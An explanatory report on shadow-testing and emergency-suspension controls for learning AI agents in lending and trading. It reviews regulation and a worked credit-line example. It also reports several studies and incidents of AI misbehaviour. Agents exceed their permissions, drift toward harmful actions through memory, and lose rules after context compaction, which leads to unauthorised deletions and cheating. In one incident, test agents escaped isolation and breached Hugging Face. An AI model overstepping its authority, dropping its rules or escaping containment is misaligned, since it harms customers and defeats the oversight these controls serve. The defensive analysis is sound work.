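# Shadow testing and emergency suspension of learning agents in automated finance

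## Shadow tests and kill switches in automated finance, and what learning agents change

Shadow testing means running an automated decision system on live inputs while preventing its decisions from taking effect. A kill switch immediately but temporarily removes some or all of such a system's power to act. Banks, lenders and trading firms use the two together, with shadow tests giving some assurance before a new system can affect anything and kill switches limiting the damage if that assurance was misplaced. Both practices developed around software that behaved the same way from day to day and acted through one known channel. Some newer systems change themselves as they work, or act in several other systems at once, and both practices must be adapted for them.

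### From input to action

When a small business asks its bank for a larger credit line, software collects the firm's account history, recent payments and credit bureau file. A statistical model turns these into a score, usually an estimate of how likely the firm is to default. A rule approves the request if the score is below, say, 4% and declines it if the score is above that. Other programs then change the limit and write to the customer. Trading follows the same pattern, but faster. When a price moves, a program works out whether to buy, how much and at what price, and sends an order to an exchange.

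A system's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. A programmer may have written the policy as code, or it may be in the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), where nobody can read it directly. An *agent* is a software system that chooses and carries out actions in other systems, so a program that only gives a loan officer a score is not an agent. A *learning agent* is an agent whose policy changes in use, because it updates its weights, stores memories of past cases or retains experience in some other way.

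All the major US banks run AI agents in areas such as wealth management and payments, according to a November 2026 Reuters story that Hindustan Times published as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. Published designs go further and let the agent learn. *Agentic AI for Autonomous, Explainable, and Real-Time Credit Risk Decision-Making* (2026) proposes an agent that makes credit decisions itself and keeps learning from borrowers' outcomes. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) also concerns self-changing agents in credit pipelines, but limits the changes to the harness, the software around the language model.

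### Testing, release and review

A lender normally tries a new decision strategy on old data first. *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, from the US credit-scoring company FICO, contrasts this simulation with champion/challenger testing. Simulation projects results from history, while champion/challenger testing produces actual results because the new strategy decides real cases alongside the old one. A shadow test falls between the two. The firm feeds each incoming application to both the live system and the new one, records both decisions, and acts only on the live system's.

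*Shadow mode deployments* (2020), a practitioner's blog post, distinguishes a shadow run, which checks whether a system works at all, from a later live experiment on a share of customers, which tests whether it helps the business. The post speculates that regulation may hinder such experiments in credit scoring, which would make shadow runs more attractive there. However, a shadow run can't reveal anything that depends on how customers react to the new system's decisions. If the new system would have approved a firm that the live one declined, the team doesn't learn whether that firm would have repaid.

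Securities trading has the most complete rules for the steps after testing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must test its algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorise each release. Before release, the firm must also set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it may use. Each year, the firm must revalidate its algorithms and controls and test whether they can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

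The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, examined ten firms that trade on their own account. It describes testing in simulation, followed by a slow, phased release. Some firms sent small pilot trades into the live market and scrutinised each one. At some firms, the simulations covered too narrow a range of market conditions.

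A *review* is a periodic check at which people decide whether to approve a system for continued use. The *approved policy* is the exact version that passes, together with its settings, memory and tools.

### The kill switch in trading law

Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6, headed "Kill functionality", sets out the kill switch in its most definite legal form. In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from individual traders, trading desks and clients, at any or all of the trading venues it connects to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent. The EU version, which Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* reproduces, has applied since 3 January 2018, and the UK kept the same wording after it left the Union.

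The rest of the article depends on the duty to trace each order. Cancelling *all* orders needs no labels, but cancelling *any* of them, such as those of one faulty algorithm while forty others keep trading, is possible only if each order identifies the program that produced it. *Emergency Controls*, a help page from the trading software maker CQG, describes a screen where the operator can cancel working orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm ID, and can limit the request to buys or sells. The operator then has to confirm the request.

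Article 12 also covers less than its name suggests, because it applies only to unfilled orders. It cannot undo completed trades, and cancelling a batch of orders does not by itself prevent the algorithm from sending another a millisecond later. Article 14 of the same European Commission regulation addresses these gaps by requiring the firm to have arrangements for shutting the algorithm down and managing outstanding orders and positions without creating disorderly trading conditions.

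In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, answered that a firm need not integrate its systems so that one button cancels every order, in every asset class, for both the firm and its clients. A firm with several trading systems may rely on a mixture of procedures and switches, but it should be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately with a single decision.

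Asking whether one decision takes effect everywhere is a better standard than requiring a button, and it also applies well in other settings. A firm's button might be connected to only one of its five systems, which would not be enough. To meet the broader standard, the firm has to know every system the decision must reach.

Trading firms also have a backstop if their own kill switch fails. Technical standards in the FCA's handbook require a trading venue to be able to suspend a member's access and cancel the member's unexecuted orders itself.

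Lenders have no such detailed rulebook. US banks subject their models to "effective challenge", the supervisors' term for critical analysis by independent people with the competence and standing to change how the bank uses a model. But new supervisory guidance issued in April 2026, SR 26-2, excluded generative and agentic AI. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) explains that each bank's own risk management is now responsible for controls on such tools. The EU's AI Act classes creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use and requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The law professor Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. Algorithmic trading, which has precise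 stopping rules, is for now outside the Act's high-risk list.

### Hard and soft blocks

A kill switch is for emergencies. Most of the time, a trading firm relies on checks it runs on each order before sending it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, sorts these checks into two kinds.

A hard block stops any order that exceeds a set limit on price, value, volume or number of messages. The trader cannot override it, even with a colleague's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit with its risk and compliance staff. A soft block has a lower threshold and alerts the trader and the monitoring staff. The trader may still go ahead, preferably only after a deliberate act such as retyping the order. A firm might set the soft block at €800,000 and the hard block at €1 million. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends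 soft ones.

Algorithms often split a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, and a limit on each child order will never catch a parent order that is far too big. In the briefing, ESMA therefore wants limits on both, plus a running check on the total. This matters a good deal for lending, because the same problem arises with any agent that makes thousands of small, unremarkable decisions.

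Blocks act on single orders. A *trigger* is a condition that, when met, starts a suspension or a review. Under a simple trigger in RTS 6, the trading system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

### Three assumptions

This practice assumes that the policy stays fixed between reviews, that its actions pass through one outlet the firm controls, and that stopping new output ends the harm. The rules leave these assumptions mostly unstated.

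They hold up reasonably well for an ordinary trading algorithm. People change the code, and they need approval to do so. Orders leave through a gateway, and the FCA found many firms running their checks on an internal server, so an order that failed them could not get out. An unexecuted order is also about as easy to reverse as anything in finance, since nobody has yet acted on it. Learning agents and agents that work in many systems strain each of these.

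*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that keeps a memory of past conversations and the ratings customers gave. Because refunds tend to earn good ratings, the agent may start offering them to people who never asked for one. Its policy has then changed, even though nobody has released a new version and the model's weights are identical to those that passed review.

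The researchers tested the mechanism by placing 40 hand-written histories from sales, service, medicine and finance in the memory of agents built on seven leading models. In more than 60% of cases, top models took the action with the best past record even though this harmed the user or the business. The cases were constructed and the models are now over a year old, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this happens in a bank, but it does show that memory alone can cause this behavior. In a separate test, a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it distilled strategies from its own earlier programming work.

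This is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on periodic review, because much of the change can come early. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports on agents that learned in a simulated household, storing experience only from harmless tasks, with a safety check every 20 learning steps. The attack success rate rose sharply near the start and then levelled off. None of the models returned to its original level of safety, and safety kept declining in runs beyond 800 steps. If a credit agent drifted in the same way, the change would come soon after a review and the bank would be exposed to it until the next one. ESMA has noticed a milder version of this problem in trading, where small recalibrations can add up to an untested change.

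The idea of a single outlet failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have had no way out. By Perez's account, some 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI could have switched the agents off, but it needed four more days to trace the intrusion to them.

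The incident occurred in a hacking test and harmed no bank. But an agent can act through several systems without breaking out of anything, because a bank may have given it credentials for them. Stopping it at one point may then leave the activity running elsewhere, a general problem Perez describes. Banks seem to recognize this. Sources in the Hindustan Times report say banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. They are also studying how to detect an agent that has begun using a human employee's credentials.

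Harm can continue after an agent's output stops. Halting an agent that has just sold off a client's portfolio does not undo the sales. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that kill switches and rollbacks may fail where an agent takes consequential, irreversible actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. How much anyone can reverse depends on what the agent did and who has relied on it since.

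Shutting down an agent can also do harm. If a bank suspends a fraud-detection agent to stop its mistakes, the agent also stops catching fraud. This is presumably why banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, as one source in the same Reuters story says they are.

### The credit-line agent, an invented example

A hypothetical bank runs a learning agent that decides whether to raise the credit lines of small businesses. The agent makes 2,000 decisions over a ten-hour day, each on a request for a $5,000 increase. At its last review, it was approving 60% of requests. It updates itself every night from the day's results, and the bank reviews it every 90 days.

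That comes to 200 decisions an hour, or one every 18 seconds. At the approved rate, the agent makes 1,200 approvals a day, granting $6 million of new credit, or $10,000 a minute. Each percentage point added to the approval rate adds 20 approvals and $100,000 of credit a day. If the agent works every day, it makes 180,000 decisions and updates itself 90 times between reviews. A hard block on the size of a single decision would not help, because every decision is for $5,000.

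The approval rate can also change because the applicants do. If sounder businesses apply in the spring and approvals rise to 65%, the agent may still be applying exactly the rule that passed review. A *policy change* is a difference in what the agent would do in the same situation. To distinguish it from a change in the applicants, the bank can keep a *reference copy*, a frozen copy of the approved policy that runs in shadow on the same applications. Unlike in the usual shadow test, the old version is the one whose decisions have no effect.

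The agent acts in five systems:

- the credit ledger, where it records the customer's new limit
- the payment gateway, where it makes the extra money available to draw
- customer messaging, through which it tells the customer the result
- the collections queue, the list of overdue accounts for staff to chase, where it adds and removes names
- an outside loan-sale broker, a separate company that finds buyers for loans and to which it offers some of the new debt

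Suppose the working day begins at eight and a manager halts the agent at two in the afternoon. By then it has made 1,200 decisions and, at the approved rate, granted $3.6 million. The halt prevents the next decision, due within 18 seconds. Some customers have already drawn the money and spent it on stock. Other cases are *unfinished actions*, which were begun or queued before the halt but are not yet complete in every system they touch. For example, the ledger may show a new limit that the gateway has not yet released, or a customer may have received a message promising credit that the ledger does not show. Unless the halt also covers learning, the agent will still update itself that night on the decisions that worried the manager.

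The broker is a harder case because its system belongs to another company, so the bank cannot switch anything off there. The bank can revoke the agent's credentials, or it can arrange beforehand for the agent to hold only a *lease*, a permission that expires unless someone renews it. Either would prevent further offers, but a loan that the broker sold at noon would already belong to someone else.

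## Recording the approved policy and deciding what counts as a change

A bank can tell that its agent has changed only if it kept an exact record of the agent it approved. For ordinary software that record is short, because a version number identifies the code and the code determines the behavior. An agent built on a language model needs a longer record, because its behavior also depends on the wording of its instructions, what it has stored from earlier cases, which tools it can use and, often, a model that another company runs and updates.

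### The version record

A good record lets someone who had no part in building the agent reconstruct it and get the same decisions on the same applications. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, set a similar standard in its 2025 draft guidelines on AI. According to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth*, auditors should be able to reproduce an institution's results from its documentation. For the credit-line agent, the record would need at least these parts:

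| Part of the agent | What the bank records | How it can change without a release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A stored copy of each model the bank owns, with a fingerprint | Nightly updates or scheduled retraining |
| Instructions | The full text of every prompt, including the lending rules | A summary replaces the original text during a long task |
| Memory | A snapshot of everything stored, and the rules for adding and retrieving entries | Each new case adds an entry |
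| Tools and permissions | Every tool, its version, and what the agent may do with it in each of the five systems | Staff add a tool, or the broker alters its own interface |
| Outside model | The vendor's exact dated version and its settings | The vendor puts a new model behind the same name |
| Data sources | Each feed and the definition of each field | The credit bureau calculates a field differently |
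| Limits | Credit caps, hard blocks and triggers | Someone edits a threshold |
| Learning procedure | What the agent learns from, how often, and how far one update may move it | The mix of recent cases shifts |

A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. The bank can use it to tell that a file has changed, but not whether any decisions have. A learning agent's weights get a new fingerprint every night, even if every applicant would receive the same decision as the day before. With a vendor's model, the bank usually has no file to fingerprint.

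So the record also needs a sample of the agent's behavior. The bank could choose 10,000 past applications, run the approved agent on all of them and store the decisions. When it later runs a newer version on the same applications, any difference in the decisions must come from the agent. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the bank should run the approved agent several times to see how much its decisions vary when nothing has changed.

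Stored applications become less representative as new kinds of businesses apply, which is one reason to keep running a reference copy of the agent on live applications too. But a reference copy built on a vendor's model works only while the vendor offers that version. After that, the stored decisions may be the only remaining record of the agent the bank approved.

Each live decision should also carry the identifier of the version that made it, much as RTS 6 requires each order to be traceable to an algorithm. By the fiftieth day the credit-line agent will have gone through fifty versions, and staff investigating a bad decision need to know which one to examine.

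### Updates and retraining

An online update adjusts the agent's weights using recent results. Retraining fits the model again on newer or more data. People usually plan a retraining, so it looks more like a release, although a bank can schedule it to run automatically and stop reviewing the results.

Learning from recent results is difficult in lending because it takes time to find out whether a borrower will repay. If a business gets a larger credit line on Monday, all the agent can see by Monday night is that the customer drew the money and didn't complain. If it learns from signals like these, approving will look safer than it is, and the approval rate may gradually rise. The agent also never finds out whether the businesses it declined would have repaid, so it doesn't learn from mistaken declines.

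Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs ("feedback loops").

### Memory and tools

Memory can change an agent without any training, as the refund example showed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a mechanism in which the agent retrieves the well-rated interactions most similar to the current case and uses them as a guide.

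Shao and colleagues found that training a model on its own experience eroded safety cumulatively, whereas a specific incident in an agent's memory could be enough to trigger the change. Suppose the credit-line agent remembers a florist whose overdue account cleared soon after a credit increase, and it begins approving every florist. If florists make 20 of the day's 2,000 requests and the agent used to approve 12 of them, the change adds 8 approvals. Few people would notice the resulting 0.4-point rise in the overall approval rate, even though the approval rate for florists has risen from 60% to 100%.

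New tools matter because they let the agent do things nobody tested it doing. A tool can also change while keeping its name. The same request from the agent has a different effect if the outside broker's system used to hold each offer until a bank employee confirmed it and now lists the loan at once.

### Vendor updates and overreach

Many vendors let customers request a model by a general name, which points to whichever version the vendor currently serves. A bank should instead request a dated version, so that it keeps running the model it approved, and treat a move to the next version as a change that needs approval. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that vendors may not hand over the underlying code, data or methods, so the bank may be unable to inspect the new model directly.

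More capable models don't reliably stay within their permissions. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks that each offered a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but could also search a manager's mailbox for background. No attacker is involved, and nobody tells the agent to overstep. The study covered 13 models and 25,207 runs, and the most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of their runs. In the finance and e-commerce tasks, all the models together overstepped in 40% of runs.

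These rates are high partly because the researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, so the figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Agents usually didn't need to overstep, since at least one run finished the job within bounds on 86% of the tasks analyzed. However, a human auditor who checked 20 tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

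Overreach of this kind isn't a policy change, since the agent would have done the same thing on the day it was approved. But the record should list both the systems an agent's credentials can open and what the bank wants it to do there. Overreach also matters when a vendor updates its model. Among the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, Cao and colleagues found overreach in 45% of runs for the smallest, 61% for a mid-sized one and 43% for the largest. A bank switching between them couldn't have predicted whether overreach would rise or fall, so it would have had to rerun its tests.

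### Instructions lost in compression

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software around the model usually has a model summarize the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction from the discarded text, the agent continues without it.

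In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether models still follow a rule after their context is compacted into a summary. Each session began with a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, continued with ordinary work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule when the full text was in view. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. There were no violations when a judge model found that the rule had survived in the summary, compared with violations in 38% of cases when it had not. Chen also wrote summaries with and without the rule to test its effect directly. One model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when it was restored. This is strong evidence that losing the rule causes the violations.

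Compaction raised violations of an organization's own rules, such as spending limits and approved regions, by 50 points, compared with 6 points for general norms, such as not destroying a production database, which models often follow without being told. Most of a bank's lending rules are its own, so they are more vulnerable to this effect. A model may have learned in training not to disclose a customer's social security number, but it can't apply this bank's requirement of a second signature for firms under two years old unless the instruction is in its context.

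Chen found that the model writing the summary mattered more than the model acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from those of another model, DeepSeek. Across the models, cutting the summary from 300 words to 15 raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%. The version record should therefore name the summarizing model, its prompt and the summary's length limit, even though these are easy to dismiss as implementation details.

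Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use than Chen's short sessions and deliberately tight summaries. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, which is still worrying. In wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

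Both experiments relied largely on smaller or cheaper models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models from earlier in the year on programming tasks that ran for hours. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of the three were missing from the summary after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. The losses grew because each summary was written from the one before and nothing put a lost rule back. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.7.

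For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting more often made little difference to how well they did the work. A bank that monitors only the quality of an agent's output could easily miss the loss of rules. In these runs, however, the cheating started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it began.

Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The next summary omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing a prohibition, though it may then do the work incorrectly.

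Summaries can also contain permissions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared agents' summaries with a ledger of what they were allowed to do. On fresh tasks, two small models wrote unsupported restrictions into 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, and unsupported permissions into 0.1% and 1.3%. One summary included an approval that the approver had since withdrawn. Replacing the false permissions with neutral text cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu made the 120-run comparison only after seeing the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. False permissions were rare, but at the 1.3% rate, an agent that wrote ten summaries a day would record one about every eight days.

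Chen's software eliminated the violations by putting the rule back word for word after every compaction, which took only about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words). Rules in the system message, the standing instructions that the software keeps at the start of every conversation, also survived. Wang and colleagues stored instructions separately from the summary and kept over 90% of them. The bank should also enforce any important lending rule in the ledger or the payment gateway, where a bad summary can't affect it.

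### Ninety small steps

Suppose each nightly update raises the credit-line agent's approval rate by 0.1 percentage points. The bank runs each new version on its 10,000 stored applications, and an alarm goes off if the approval rate differs from the previous night's by 1 percentage point or more.

The approved agent accepted 6,000 of the 10,000 applications. Each update adds ten to that number, so comparing each version with the previous one shows only a tenth of the difference that would trigger the alarm. After 90 updates, the agent accepts 6,900 applications, and its approval rate has risen from 60% to 69% without triggering the alarm.

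If the live applications resemble the stored ones, each extra point means $100,000 more credit a day. The bank grants the expected amount on the first day, $10,000 more than expected on the second, $20,000 more on the third, and so on. Over the 90 days, the extra credit totals about $40 million, on top of the $540 million the bank expected to grant.

The alarm fails because its baseline changes each time the agent is updated. If the bank compares each version with the approved policy instead, the difference grows to 0.2 points, then 0.3, and reaches the 1-point threshold after the tenth update. By then the extra credit is $450,000. The threshold, the test data and the cost of running the check stay the same.

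A nightly comparison is still useful for identifying the update responsible for a sudden jump, but it can't be the main check. Watching the daily approval rate isn't enough either. With only 2,000 decisions a day, the rate will move by about a percentage point through chance alone, and changes in who applies can also move it.

Reviews can bring back the same problem. If the reviewers approve the 69% agent because it has been running without trouble, 69% becomes the new baseline. Four such reviews would take the rate to 96% in about a year. So only a review should be able to move the baseline, and the reviewers should see how far the agent has moved from both the first version the bank approved and the latest one. They may have good reasons to accept the higher rate, but they should at least know that they are accepting it.

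### What supervisors treat as a change

ESMA comes closest to directly addressing what counts as a change. In its February 2026 briefing, it defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk profile or compliance. Firms must timestamp, approve and record every material change, then test the algorithm again. ESMA also asks them to guard against small recalibrations adding up.

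ESMA's examples cover much of the table above. They include retraining a machine learning component, replacing a data feed or an outside provider, using an algorithm in a new market, and changing the logic of the kill switch. The list omits accumulated memory and compressed instructions, but it isn't meant to be complete, and both could clearly alter behavior.

Taken literally, the definition would make every nightly update to a learning agent a material change, because every update *may* alter behavior. The firm would then have to test and approve 90 versions a quarter. ESMA presumably didn't intend this, since it discusses small recalibrations separately. The briefing sets no limit on how many small changes can add up before they count as material, so each firm has to choose its own. It also covers only trading, not lending.

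US bank supervisors have said less. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because they consider it novel and rapidly changing, but the guidance still covers other AI models. It would therefore seem to cover a scoring model that retrains every night, but not the agent that acts on the scores. Even for the models it covers, the Federal Reserve describes monitoring mainly as a response to changes in products, clients or markets. It says little about models that change themselves, except that the timing of validation depends partly on how often a model changes.

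The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin accompanying the guidance, said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Asking the industry for information would be an early step towards rules for agents.

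Singapore went further on 7 October 2026, when MAS issued its final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, lists them as applying to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The guidelines build on earlier work with the industry, including *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), which describes good practices MAS found at selected banks, some of them on monitoring and change management.

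Each institution must keep an inventory of its AI. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, the inventory should record the approved modes of use, the training data and the people accountable for each system. This is a start on a version record, but a learning agent's record would also need to cover its memory and permissions, among other things. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that another company built or runs. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that institutions should consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside service if they can't reduce its risk to a level they accept.

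Institutions should meet the guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management systems, including the inventory, from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls, including testing, monitoring and change management, from 7 October 2028. MAS therefore expects a bank to list its learning agents a year before it expects the bank to control how they change. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents. According to Fintech News Singapore, the 2025 draft let each institution decide which retraining or updates were significant enough to need another round of validation. That is sensible for a regulator that covers everyone from insurers to payment firms, but it leaves open what a bank should count as a significant change, as ESMA's briefing does.

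### Approving each version or approving a range

The strictest rule would require people to approve every version before it goes live. With nightly updates, this would probably become a formality. Staff would have a few hours to examine a version that differs from the last in ten of every 10,000 decisions, and after a month of nearly identical reports, most would stop reading them.

The bank could instead approve a range of change in advance. At the review, it might decide that the credit-line agent may go on learning under these conditions:

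- its approval rate on the stored applications stays between 58% and 62%
- no more than 500 of the 10,000 decisions differ from those of the approved policy
- no industry or region moves by more than 5 points
- its instructions, tools, permissions and data sources stay the same

A new version goes live only if it meets all of them. Otherwise the last version inside the range stays in use, and people look at what happened.

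With the steady drift above, the agent would reach 62% after 20 updates, and the next update would take it outside the approved range. The bank would learn about the problem in the third week instead of at the end of the quarter, and the extra credit could never exceed $200,000 a day. But the agent might then stay at 62% for the remaining weeks. Reviewers should therefore approve a range only if they would accept the worst behavior it allows, and they should test versions near the edges as well as the one in the middle.

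A range also protects only against changes in what the bank measures. An agent could approve 60% of applicants all quarter while replacing sound businesses with weak ones, so the list includes a cap on how many individual decisions may change. The florist case would pass the approval-rate condition, and the bank would catch it only if it counts florists as a separate industry. Ranges don't work for all-or-nothing changes, such as gaining access to the loan-sale broker, so new tools, permissions and vendor models need individual approval whatever the bank decides about learning.

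Most lenders may be better off with a less ambitious option, in which a separate copy of the agent learns every night while the version making real decisions stays fixed. Once a week or once a month, the bank tests the copy and decides whether to release it. This cuts approvals from 90 a quarter to 13 or 3, few enough for people to take seriously. The live version adapts more slowly, but a lender that has to wait months to see who defaults loses little by waiting another week to act on what it has learned. In fraud detection, criminals change their methods quickly, so the extra risk of an approved range may be worth taking.

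Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. But under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. A statement that the agent will improve with experience is unlikely to qualify. A list of conditions like the one above has a better chance, because someone can check whether a given version meets them. A bank that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it can take on the provider's duties, so it needs to know which changes the vendor's documentation covers.

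The Act, as passed in 2024, applied the high-risk requirements to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The high-risk list is narrow in finance. It covers assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, and pricing and risk assessment for their life and health insurance, and it exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. The credit-line agent lends to small businesses, so it would generally fall outside the list when the borrower is a company, but may well fall inside it when the borrower is a sole trader whose personal credit file decides the outcome.

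## Running a shadow test on an agent that acts

With a version record, the bank knows exactly what it is testing. A shadow test is simple if the system only produces scores, but an agent is harder to test because it needs a response to most of its actions before it can choose the next one. When it requests a balance from the ledger, something has to return one. When it tries to raise a customer's limit, something has to confirm the new limit, even though the real one hasn't changed.

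### The procedure

Suppose the bank wants to replace the current version of its credit-line agent with a new version, the candidate. The test goes like this:

1. The bank copies every input that reaches the live agent, including customers' replies and error messages, and passes it to the candidate in the same order.
2. It gives the candidate separate credentials that can't change anything in the five systems, and a separate memory.
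3. A proxy, a program that sits between the candidate and its tools, intercepts every call that would change something.
4. The proxy returns a response so that the candidate can carry on.
5. The proxy logs each proposed action in full, along with the information the candidate had and where each response came from.
6. Staff compare the proposed actions with what the live agent did.
7. If the results are good enough, the bank releases the candidate under tight limits.

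The candidate's credentials must prevent it from acting on live accounts. Telling it not to act isn't enough, since Cao and colleagues found that capable models often exceed their permissions without being prompted to. The instruction would also reveal that this is a test, which could change how the candidate behaves. The candidate and the live agent also need separate memories. Otherwise, the live agent might read the candidate's note that a florist had already received an increase and turn the florist down.

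The best time to intercept a write is after the candidate has specified the whole call and before any system has received it. *Cordon* (2026), a proposal for handling an agent's tool calls as transactions, sorts existing safeguards by when they act. Early safeguards can block an effect before it does damage, while later ones can inspect more of what the agent did but may be too late to prevent something irreversible. Intercepting the finished call shows the bank the exact account and amount at no risk, but not whether the ledger would have accepted the change.

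If the proxy returns an error when the candidate tries to make a change, the candidate may retry or look for a workaround, and the bank then studies its reaction to a fault the live agent never encountered. If the proxy reports success, everything the candidate reads afterwards must reflect the change. Suppose the candidate raises a limit from $20,000 to $25,000, then checks the ledger, which still shows $20,000. It may raise the limit again, and the log will show a double increase that the test caused. The proxy should therefore keep a private list of the candidate's changes and apply them to whatever the candidate reads later.

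Staff should compare effects, not wording. Two versions may check the payment history and the credit file in opposite orders and still grant the same customer the same amount. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple risk score for shadow tests of systems that manage communication networks:

risk difference = predicted cost of the shadow action − predicted cost of the live action

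A positive score means the shadow action looks riskier in that situation. In lending, the cost predictions are the weak point because the bank often can't observe what the candidate's choice would have led to.

### Four ways to answer a tool call

| Source of the response | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Live read-only access | How the candidate handles today's real data, including gaps and delays | What follows from its own writes |
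| Recorded responses | What it decides on exactly the information the live agent received | Anything that follows a call the live agent didn't make |
| Simulated system | Whole tasks, including outages and other rare conditions | Behavior of the real system that the builders left out or didn't know about |
| Test copy of the system | Whether the real software accepts its writes, and what state they leave behind | How customers and other companies react |

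Recorded responses are the most faithful when the candidate makes the same requests as the live agent, but the candidate's requests soon differ. If the live agent requested 12 months of payments and the candidate requests 24, there is no recording to return.

A simulator can answer any call, but it needs the right starting data. *MCP-Persona* (2026), which compared simulated tools with real ones, notes that a simulator may fail simply because it lacks a record of a particular user. Its researchers worked out the state of the real system before each recorded task and loaded it into the simulator. A bank would need a snapshot of each customer's accounts at the time of the request.

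Simulation is also the only convenient way to test outages, because a month-long shadow test on live data won't show how the agent handles them if the bank's data providers happen to stay up. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* ran credit pipelines on 23,000 cases in which data providers sometimes failed to respond. When a source needed for the compliance decision was missing, the correct action was to pass the case to a person. The basic pipeline decided anyway in 55% of those cases. Adding a layer that checked the evidence and tried to recover it cut this to 6.5%.

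The Brazilian digital bank Nubank tests its customer-support agents with simulated customers and simulated tool responses. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) say this leaves out the behavior of the systems behind the tools, their delays, their lasting state and any side effects. A test copy of those systems covers some of this, but the credit-line bank can copy only its own four systems. It depends on the loan-sale broker for whatever test site the broker offers.

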